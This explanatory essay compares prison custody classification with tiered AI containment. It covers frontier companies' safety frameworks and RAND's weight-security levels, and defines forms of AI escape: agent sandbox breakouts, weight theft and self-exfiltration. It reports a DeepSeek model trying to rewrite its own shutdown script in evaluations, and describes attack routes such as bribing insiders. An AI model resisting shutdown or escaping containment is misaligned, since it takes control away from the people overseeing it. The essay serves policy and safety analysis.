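# Tiered containment levels for AI systems and the evidence from escapes

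## Prison custody levels and what counts as an AI escape

A prison system estimates the risk that each inmate poses and assigns the inmate to one of a handful of custody levels, each with its own fences, staffing and rules. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and AI security researchers have proposed similar levels for AI systems. The AI company Anthropic has AI Safety Levels (ASL), which call for stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level below.

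Developers could hold AI systems at graded security levels, as prisons hold inmates. The case for this is that heavy security is expensive and slows down useful work, so it should be kept for the systems that could do the most harm. It is less clear whether anyone can pick the right level before something goes wrong, and whether staff will carry out the measures that a level requires on paper. Prisons have decades of experience with both problems, although AI systems, unlike prisoners, can be copied.

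### How a prison assigns a level

Prison systems use custody classification to score an inmate's risk and assign a security level. The US federal system is a useful example because its manual, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Inmate Security Designation and Custody Classification* (2019), contains the whole scoring form. Staff at a central office in Texas fill in the form from court and probation records, a database adds up the points, and the total falls into one of the bands below. The bands date from 2006 and still apply. The descriptions of fences and housing come from the Bureau's public guide to its institutions.

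| Level | Points (men) | Points (women) | Perimeter | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0–11 | 0–15 | Little or no fencing | Dormitories |
| Low | 12–15 | 16–30 | Double fence | Mostly dormitories or cubicles |
| Medium | 16–23 | No such level | Strengthened, often a double fence with electronic detection | Mostly cells |
| High | 24 and over | 31 and over | Walls or reinforced fences | Cells, with close control of movement |

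The number of staff per inmate also rises with each level. A fifth type, Administrative, covers institutions with a special mission, such as hospitals and pretrial detention centres. Most of these can take inmates with any score.

An invented inmate, aged 30, has an eight-year sentence for breaking and entering. The offence counts as moderate and gives him 3 points. One earlier prison term adds 2. Three years ago, towards the end of that term, he walked out of a halfway house without violence, and a disciplinary hearing found him guilty, which adds 3. His age adds 4, and a failed drug test two years ago adds 1. He has a high school equivalency certificate, no record of violence and no charges pending elsewhere, so those items add nothing. He would have earned a deduction of 3 if he had reported to prison by himself after sentencing, but marshals brought him in. His total is 13, and he goes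 to a Low security prison.

The Bureau also has rules, called Public Safety Factors, that set a minimum level whatever the score. If he had broken out of a fenced prison instead of leaving a halfway house, he would still get 3 points for escape and 13 in all, but the factor for breakouts from secure custody would place him in at least Medium. Other factors keep sex offenders out of Minimum security camps and send male members of certain gangs to High security. A man with more than 30 years left to serve also goes to High, even if he scores 5. The Bureau can waive any of these rules in a particular case.

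Staff can also override the scoring form and place someone at a different level. The Bureau records each override as a "Management Variable", and the central office has to approve it. Some overrides reflect a judgment that the score understates or overstates the danger. Others are due to a shortage of beds, medical treatment, a judge's recommendation or the distance from the inmate's home. An override that raises the level for security reasons expires within 24 months, so that someone has to review it.

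In May 2026 the Bureau amended the manual to let the Attorney General choose an inmate's prison directly in certain circumstances. Three members of Congress objected in a letter published by the Office of Representative Ross (2026). They cited Ghislaine Maxwell, whose crimes included sex trafficking of a minor. The Bureau had moved her from a Low security prison to a camp in August 2025. The manual bars sex offenders from camps unless the Bureau grants a waiver, and according to the letter the Bureau had produced no record of one. Whatever the reason for her transfer, a scoring system offers limited assurance if outsiders cannot see who overrode a score and why.

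Under the Code of Federal Regulations, staff must classify a new inmate within 28 days of arrival and hold a programme review at least every 180 days. They rescore his security about seven months after arrival and then at least once a year. The review form keeps the original items and adds six on time served and conduct, for which a higher score is better. Suppose the invented inmate has joined several programmes, impressed the staff, stayed out of trouble and kept in touch with his family. Early in his sentence, this record gives him 19 conduct points. For someone with a base score of 13, a table in the manual converts those points into a deduction of 3, so his new total is 10, which is in the Minimum band.

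So within a year, a man who once walked out of a halfway house has a score low enough for a camp with little or no fence. Staff must then refer him for transfer or seek an override to keep him where he is. If he had broken out of a secure prison, the rule on serious escapes would still keep him at Medium. An early disciplinary finding of the most serious kind, together with poor marks for everything else, would instead add 3 points and move him up to Medium.

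The review also sets how closely staff supervise a prisoner inside the prison, on a separate scale from "Community" to "Maximum". A newcomer to a Low-security prison starts at "In" and may not work outside the fence. The form's result is only a recommendation. The staff team or the warden decides, normally moves the prisoner one step at a time, and must write down the reasons if they reject it.

An inmate's level depends on budgets and available space as well as risk, so it can also fall for reasons unrelated to conduct. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Strategic Expansion of Minimum-Security Camp Utilization* (2026) announced that inmates with a date for a halfway house or home confinement would start moving to camps. The Bureau wants to prepare them for release, fill underused camps and save money. It excludes sex offenders, terrorists and inmates with recent serious misconduct, among others.

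### Categories A to D in England and Wales

England's prison custody levels followed a single escape. The Spectator's *Prison security or public safety?* (1969) recounts how George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, escaped from Wormwood Scrubs prison in London on 22 October 1966. Two days later the government set up an inquiry under Lord Mountbatten, a former head of the armed forces. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, told the House of Commons that escapes had not been increasing (Hansard, 1967). Escapes from closed prisons had peaked at 114 in 1961, and no later year had come near that number. Blake's escape prompted the inquiry, though Jenkins was uneasy about prison security in general.

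Mountbatten recommended four categories of prisoner. Category A is for prisoners whose escape would be highly dangerous to the public, the police or the state. Category B is for those whose escape must be made very difficult. Category C prisoners cannot be trusted in an open prison but lack the means or the will for a determined escape attempt, and Category D prisoners can be trusted in an open prison. Category A depends on how much harm an escape would do, not on how likely the prisoner is to try, whereas the American form combines the two.

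Mountbatten also wanted to hold the Category A prisoners in one new fortress on the Isle of Wight. In 1968 a committee under Leon Radzinowicz, a Cambridge criminologist, advised against this because it feared that a prison full of the most dangerous men would become repressive and very hard to run. It proposed spreading them among several prisons with strong perimeters, where they would live among less dangerous inmates, and the government agreed. A 1972 article, available from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies (2025), accepted that dispersal would probably cause fewer problems on balance. It added that the dispute had "never really been about security" and had far more to do with control over men who faced almost endless sentences and would be difficult to manage wherever they lived.

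That reasoning is weak for AI models because they do not riot. If only the perimeter matters, concentrating copies of a model in fewer data centres looks better, because each additional data centre is another place to guard.

### Three events that people call an AI escape

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to act over many steps. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems and from the internet. Weight exfiltration is any unauthorised copying of model weights out of the developer's systems. It is called self-exfiltration when the model itself does the copying.

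People use "AI escape" for at least three different events:

- An agent reaches systems outside its sandbox, as happened in several incidents in 2026. In the usual arrangement the sandbox holds only the agent's tools and files, while the weights sit on separate servers. The agent can leave the sandbox without ever touching its own weights, and the developer can still stop it by shutting the model down. Whatever it did outside may of course remain.
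- A person steals the weights. This could be an employee, a spy or a criminal group, and the model need not do anything at all. The thief can then run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer has no switch that reaches the stolen copy.
- A model copies its own weights out. It has to get access to the weights, move a very large file past whatever watches the network, and find computers on which the copy can run. This comes closest to a prison break, although the original stays where it was.

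Theft of a model's weights and escape by an agent need different safeguards. A developer could prevent every theft by strictly limiting who may handle the weights, and still have an agent get loose on the internet and into another company's database. A better sandbox could help contain the agent, but it would not stop an employee with legitimate access from stealing the weights.

### What a ladder of levels has to specify

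A containment level is a defined set of measures for keeping an AI system or its weights inside a boundary. The prison examples suggest what a scale of these levels needs before anyone can apply it.

A ladder of containment levels for AI needs a defined basis for scoring. The American form scores the inmate's record and conduct, while Category A is based on the damage an escape would do. An AI ladder could score what the model can do, how it tends to behave, which tools it has, or who might want to steal it. These criteria can put the same system at different levels. A model that behaves well in every test may still be very attractive to a foreign intelligence service, and a weak model with broad access to a company's network may do more damage than a strong one that can only answer questions.

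Each level needs measures that an inspector could check. An inspector can confirm that a prison has a double fence with electronic detection, but a phrase like "appropriate security" is open to interpretation. The definition of each level should also specify the event its measures are meant to prevent, because stopping agents from leaving a sandbox requires different defences from stopping thieves from taking weights.

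Finally, the ladder needs rules for what raises or lowers a system's level, who may override the result, and for how long. A yearly review suits inmates, whose age and record change slowly, but an AI system can change in an afternoon when its developer retrains it or connects it to a new tool. Reviews on fixed dates could miss an important change, so it would be safer to also review a system whenever it changes in these ways.

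### Why the number of escapes depends on the definition

Escape counts help show whether custody levels work, but prison systems define escapes differently. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025) counts an escape when a prisoner breaches the secure perimeter of a closed prison, or overcomes an escort, and stays free for at least fifteen minutes. A prisoner caught sooner counts only if he committed an offence while free. Leaving an open prison without overcoming any physical restraint is an "abscond", which the ministry lists separately. The American counterpart is a "walkaway", which means leaving a prison or work placement that has no secure perimeter.

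In the year to March 2025 the ministry recorded 12 escapes, 57 absconds and 863 failures of temporary release, which include any breach of the conditions, such as a late return. The figures a minister gave Parliament for 1966 counted absconds as escapes too, with 85 from closed prisons and 291 from open ones (Hansard, 1968). By that older definition, there would have been about 69 escapes in 2024–25 instead of 12.

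Other countries define escapes differently. The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Preventing escapes* separates breakouts, walkaways, escapes from escort and failures to return from temporary release. For 2018/19 it shows no breakouts and four other escapes, so the count is zero or four depending on whether only breakouts are included. The United States has no national count or single definition, as the researcher Bryce Peterson explained in an NPR interview carried by GPB (2023). Some places record an escape as an attempt if the prisoner is quickly recaptured, and some count walkaways separately. Peterson's team found about 600 escapes in one year, but he would bet that the true figure is above 1,000.

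Escape statistics should include walkaways but report them separately from breakouts. A breakout shows that the barriers at some level failed. In a walkaway, someone staff trusted leaves a place with little or no barrier, so it is evidence about whether staff chose the right level. A prison system that moves many inmates to open camps may see more walkaways even though its fences are as good as ever.

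The distinction between a breakout and a walkaway also applies to AI. An agent that exploits a flaw in its sandbox has broken out, while one that uses an internet connection somebody forgot to close has done something closer to a walkaway, which needs a different remedy. A fifteen-minute rule would work poorly for AI, though. It works for prisoners because someone caught within minutes is back inside and has usually done no harm, but an agent can do a great deal in fifteen minutes. And if a thief has already passed a copy of the weights to someone else, stopping the thief does not get it back. A useful count of AI escapes would record for each case whether there was a working barrier, whether any weights got out, and what the agent or the thief could reach before someone intervened.

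## The case for levels set by what the AI can do

A capability-based ladder ranks an AI system by the harm it could do if someone misused it or if it acted against its developer's wishes. It is closer to England's Category A than to the American scoring form, because conduct does not count. A model that has behaved perfectly in every test still moves up a level once it could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

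Supporters argue that the burden of protection should match the danger a system poses, since most AI systems could not cause a catastrophe even if everyone had a copy. If a developer guarded every system as strictly as the most dangerous one, its staff would probably start working around the rules. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) calls for risk rules that are "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Exportable rules are ones that other companies could adopt.

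Supporters also want companies to write the rules before the danger arrives. Once a company has a powerful new model ready to sell, every week of extra security work costs it revenue, which makes it a bad time to start discussing how much security is enough. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described the original aim as "an internal forcing function". Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and so build them sooner.

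A published rule also lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it does, and it puts pressure on competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices led them to choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

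### From biosafety levels to AI containment

Biology laboratories have long used levels of this kind. American health agencies sort work with microbes into four biosafety levels (BSL). At BSL-1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. BSL-2 is for moderately dangerous germs, such as salmonella, and adds restricted access and protective cabinets for work that could release droplets. BSL-3 is for germs that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so the laboratory has two sets of doors and air that flows inwards. BSL-4 is for germs such as the Ebola virus, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

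AI developers have to build a model before they can find out what it can do, so they can't prepare the right containment in advance, as a laboratory can by looking up a known germ before the sample arrives.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed three grades of containment for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs about as well as people at most mental tasks. Earlier work had generally assumed an AI far cleverer than its makers, which would need near-perfect containment. Babcock and colleagues call this level of containment heavy. Under it, the AI might answer only a few yes/no questions, with the answers shuffled, or run in a data centre in a very inaccessible place.

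They expected few researchers to accept such handicaps, least of all those who thought their project would fall short of human ability. For these researchers they proposed light containment, using cheap and convenient measures such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. It would at least hold an AI until its makers noticed a breakthrough. Medium containment adds measures with modest costs, which might include using specialised hardware, testing outside supervisors with drills, or stopping the AI from building up knowledge about its researchers from one run to the next. In a race between laboratories, anyone who adopted heavy containment would fall behind, but responsible researchers might accept measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude.

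These grades mostly sort measures by how much they burden the people who use them. Babcock and colleagues left the question of which AI needs which grade to later work. They also found that every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, so they recommended layering several different barriers even for light containment.

### How a threshold triggers a standard

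Anthropic tied safeguards to particular capabilities in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels. Under the rules, if a model passes a capability threshold, Anthropic must have specified safeguards in place. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. As late as 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

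*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an if-then rule needs. The company has to choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that its safeguards work, and explain why the safeguards are enough once the danger appears. If it cannot reach the required protection, it should stop development or deployment until it can.

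From October 2024, Anthropic also had to make the case that a model was still far enough below each threshold, because fixed tests might miss a new danger. It repeated the full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to finished models, or sooner if "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms.

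Anthropic first moved up a level, to ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as chemical or biological ones. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models but could not rule it out in Opus 4. It therefore activated ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that the model had the ability.

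Some ASL-3 safeguards control how people use the model. AI systems called classifiers screen text and block dangerous requests and answers, though vetted users can get exemptions. Outsiders earn rewards for finding ways past the classifiers. Other safeguards protect the weights. Under plans Anthropic published in 2024, nobody would have permanent access to the weights, more than one person would have to authorise temporary access, and fake weights would help catch intruders.

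Anthropic later judged that ASL-3 had been feasible at reasonable cost and that it had built better filters because of the policy. This is good evidence for the if-then approach, although it comes from the company itself. The rule was useful even though nobody could say whether the model had reached the threshold, because Anthropic moved up a level when in doubt. A company would find that harder to do if the next level cost far more.

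Outsiders also depended on Anthropic to learn how well it kept its own rules. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal.

### What version 3.0 changed in February 2026

When Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, it admitted that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as an example. Its models by then passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could add safeguards because of its own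 doubt, but doubt was a weak argument for asking governments and competitors to do the same.

Anthropic did not think it could reach the upper levels alone. It cited RAND's view that SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

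Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, the company plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably mean security close to RAND's SL4. Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for safeguards already in place. For future models, it wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low rather than follow a list of specific controls, an approach it found "overly rigid".

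Anthropic also began publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on. One goal was to find more ways past its biological weapons filters than all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists that goal as completed in October, ahead of its target date.

The most controversial change was dropping the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, which will not react the same way to a report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company releases the model anyway. Anthropic replies that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the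 least careful will set the pace.

Williams and Freund largely accept that reply. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, partly because the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. They also report Anthropic's concern that if reaching a threshold triggers very burdensome measures, a company has a reason not to declare that it has reached one. On balance they prefer honesty about these limits to promises the company would not keep, though they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

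The incentive problem is the most serious of these for capability-based levels, because it would remain even in a friendlier political climate. The same company sets the threshold, tests the model and bears the cost of whatever containment the result requires. A prison service has a similar interest in filling its cheap open camps, but it does not lose its whole market to a rival if it assigns an inmate to too high a security level.

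Anthropic can still choose to pause, and version 3.1 states this more clearly. *DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model until January to improve its safeguards. Amodei describes the company's recent steps of this kind as voluntary. The delay may well make the model safer, but outsiders could not have counted on it, and predictability was one of the original reasons for having thresholds.

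### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. The fourth, for AI that automates research, has been especially hard to define.

Version 3.0 set this threshold at two years' worth of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic now counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts it as met if the pace of AI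 progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation and in a way that is likely to bring even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years of progress in one, so the two years' gains multiply. If a normal year triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

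In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

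Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as saying that it based this on expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold.

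Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time a trend shows up in test results, the research behind it has already happened, and a company that waits for proof will strengthen its safeguards too late. But the resulting measures are milder than a reader of the 2023 policy might expect. Anthropic plans ambitious security research and closer testing of its models. It also plans to keep complete records of its AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of attack or suspicious behaviour. Security strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers, again roughly SL4, remains a recommendation to the industry.

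Outside review has had some success. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. If a company published only a test score, reviewers could not criticize its reasoning in this way. Still, Anthropic can redact non-public information from METR's reviews, and some of the forecasts relevant to the November decision remain secret.

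Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading company to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but would prefer companies to honour thresholds even then. The three definitions of automated research between February and July 2026 make it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to any one of them, though they do not prove bad faith, since the concept is difficult to define.

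### From containment to security alone

The 2023 policy had "containment" measures, a term meant to cover both a model copying itself out and people stealing its weights. Critics complained that the October 2024 revision covered only "security", meaning protection against thieves. They conceded that the old ASL-3 had done little about self-exfiltration either.

The same revision weakened a related threshold. Before, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic changed the threshold to a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation. It had decided that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not require ASL-3.

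The change of wording matters less where one measure works against both threats. For example, removing standing access to the weights hinders both employees and AI agents. But a standard written to stop thieves leads a company to ask which groups of people might attack and how skilled they are. The company could meet that standard and still give its own agents far more access than it would give a stranger.

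Version 3.4 covers some of this ground in other ways. Anthropic includes AI systems among the "insiders" whose behaviour it intends to monitor, and recommends that developers restrict what AI models can reach inside the company. Three of the four thresholds come with recommendations about theft of weights, but none specifically addresses a model that copies itself out. Stelling and colleagues use the older, wider meaning, defining containment measures as security controls against both theft and self-exfiltration. They found safeguards against loss of control badly underdeveloped across the industry, and companies mostly described open research questions.

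Some researchers have also proposed "AI control levels", which would tie the restrictions and monitoring that an AI agent works under to its capabilities.

### The ladders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and DeepSeek

Eleven other companies have followed Anthropic with their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to technical limits. The scores measure what companies promise on paper, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

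| Company | Levels | What a higher level requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Four capability thresholds | Company plans, with stricter recommendations for the industry |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical Capability Levels" in each area of risk | A recommended security level for the weights and a safety review before release |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High and Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
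| DeepSeek (December 2026) | L1 to L3 in each area of risk | Further risk analysis, and committee approval to publish weights |

Google DeepMind ties protection of the weights to capability most directly. It recommends one of RAND's security levels for each critical capability, and the strictest it recommends, SL4, is for AI that could fully automate AI research. The forecasting essay *AI and Biological Risk* explains that OpenAI checks whether its models reach High or Critical capability in dangerous fields. The Critical level, unlike High, covers models still in development. This matters for containment because safeguards required only by the time of release don't protect against theft or escape during development.

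The Chinese company DeepSeek faces a different decision because it publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the company's policy summary of 3 December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals, according to another Chinese news article, *DeepSeek Sets a "Threshold" for Open Source* (Zhao, 2026).

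DeepSeek gives a model a separate level in each area by comparing it with other companies' models. Liu describes the levels as follows:

- L1 is for a model less capable than the strongest one whose weights are already public. DeepSeek can release it after the normal safety tests.
- L2 is for a model that equals or exceeds the strongest public one but falls short of the leading models that companies offer only as an online service. It needs further risk analysis and strict safeguards.
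- L3 is for a model that matches or exceeds those leading models. DeepSeek will publish its weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

From L2 upwards, an internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the publication of weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for an online service does not carry over to publication. DeepSeek also tests models intended for publication without the filters that protect its online service, since downloaded copies don't include them. In a recent evaluation by the research organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and in 12% with them. Testing only with the filters on would have understated how often the published model tries to do this.

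Comparing a model with others makes some sense, because holding one back protects people very little if they can already download something equally dangerous. But a DeepSeek model could fall from L2 to L1 because a competitor published a stronger one, even though what it could help someone do had not changed. Stelling and colleagues had warned that rules which measure risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry. Biosafety levels do not depend on what other laboratories do, so the Ebola virus stays at BSL-4 even if one of them handles it on an open bench.

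## The case for levels set by who might attack

With a capability threshold, a developer knows when a model needs strong protection, but how strong it should be depends on who might attack. RAND (2024) therefore defined each Security Level (SL) by the attacker it should stop. A developer at SL2 should withstand a lone professional hacker looking for an easy target, while one at SL5 should have a plausible defence against a foreign state that has made stealing the model a top priority.

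The main argument for this approach is that "secure" means little until the attacker is specified, and specifying one gives companies and governments a common measure. Many general security frameworks now let each organisation define its own requirements, so organisations can end up with very different ideas of what good security takes. These differences do little harm while a company risks only its own money. But if stolen weights could help someone build a weapon, the public shares the risk and can't compare one company's "robust security" with another's.

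Naming the attacker also helps a developer decide which defenses to build. Thieves choose their own route, so strong protection against hacking does not make up for an employee who takes bribes. Some routes, such as training an agent for years and having them apply for a job at the company, are realistic only for states. A company can reasonably ignore that risk if it is worried about criminals but not intelligence agencies.

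Even Anthropic's capability-based levels needed a list of attackers. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage of its policy that names the groups ASL-3 security should stop, including criminal hackers, corporate spies and the company's own employees. The passage covers state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. Levels based on capabilities and levels based on attackers are therefore compatible, since a model's capabilities determine whether it needs protection and the likely attackers determine what that protection has to withstand.

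### How RAND built the levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* deals only with theft of the weights. Weights are an attractive target because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The size of the weights helps the defender, because they can take up terabytes, so a thief needs time to move them and may be noticed.

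RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at leading AI companies. With their help, it sorted attackers into five classes, each matched to a level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited training | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
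| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The SL3 class includes both insiders and crime syndicates. An insider has far less skill and money than a syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

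RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to breaking into buildings, tampering with suppliers' products and recruiting staff. RAND found real cases of most of them. It included a few others because experts said they had happened in secret or thought they were likely to emerge.

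RAND scored the feasibility of each of the 190 pairings of an attack vector with an attacker class from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The target is an ordinary technology company at SL1, and an attack succeeds if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, which may be only one step in a longer theft. The scores roughly summarize expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about states than about amateurs.

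The scores also apply to a single attempt. If an attack has a 20% chance of working and the attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. RAND estimated that the most capable states could each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, though not all against one company.

Finally, RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it considers the minimum. Defences against an attack usually first appear at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. RAND adjusted the lists after further discussion with the experts, partly so that no single failure would expose the weights.

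### Following a bribe through the levels

Bribing an employee, or persuading one to cooperate, scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals. The score is 4, a 60–80% chance, for crime syndicates, insiders and a state's standard operations, and 5 for a state's top priorities. A state's technical skill apparently adds little here, since a criminal group can also find an unhappy employee and offer money.

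The employee may not realise they are helping an attacker. An attacker can pose as a company paying people to try a new product, or as a campaigner for a cause the employee supports. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to be trying to slow it down.

Under RAND's rule, defences against bribery belong at SL3. At SL2, a developer logs access to the weights and limits it to relevant staff, but RAND does not require SL2 to stop insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

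At SL3, the developer checks the background of every employee and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights. It also limits what a bribed employee could do. Employees can't read the weights directly and must work through software that makes copying difficult. At most 20 people can make full copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

One option at SL3 is to let researchers run their own code on a server that holds the weights, but cap its total output at, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a year. A thief might not need the full terabyte, since a compressed or partial copy can still work well, so RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. Stealing 100 gigabytes under this cap would take ten years. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps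 extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The caps would also stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

At SL4, bribing two people should not be enough to steal the weights. No two employees can physically reach them without further approval, and any change to the code that controls access waits at least 24 hours so that others can block it. The developer also adopts vetting comparable to that of the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody works on the system alone, and people with sensitive access get physical protection and counterintelligence support.

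The higher levels probably do more to make a bribed employee less useful to an attacker than to make employees harder to bribe. But the scores of 4 and 5 are for a company at SL1, so they cannot show how much each added measure lowers the risk. A developer can use the scores to choose its defences, but it needs other evidence that those defences work.

### What SL1, SL3 and SL5 require

SL1 is ordinary good practice. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps them mainly in a standard cloud provider's guarded data centres and records who uses them. Staff log in with more than a password and install software updates within about two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. The security team may consist of one person. RAND considers this adequate against only the most trivial attackers.

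SL3 requires a much larger security team, with at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is greater. The developer must keep the weights in a few central places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work, and allow no outside service to reach them. Suppliers with access to sensitive material need comparable security. The developer also needs two independent layers of defence, each of which the security team believes would hold if the other failed completely.

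SL5 requires eight such layers. The developer can store the weights in one of two ways. The first is on a network with no outside connection, where several people must approve any data leaving and the total must stay below 50 gigabytes a month. The second is in a tamperproof device that can run and adjust the model but cannot release its weights. Nobody had built such a device for AI when RAND was writing, which is one reason RAND considered SL5 out of reach then. Armed guards must protect the site, and staff may not break a security rule even to repair a failed service.

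The lower levels are a much more reliable guide than the upper ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND reflects this doubt in its wording, saying that a system at each of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but that at SL5 one could only "plausibly" claim that it stops most of them.

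### The SL5 standard

RAND left open how a company would build an SL5 facility. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. They want leading developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

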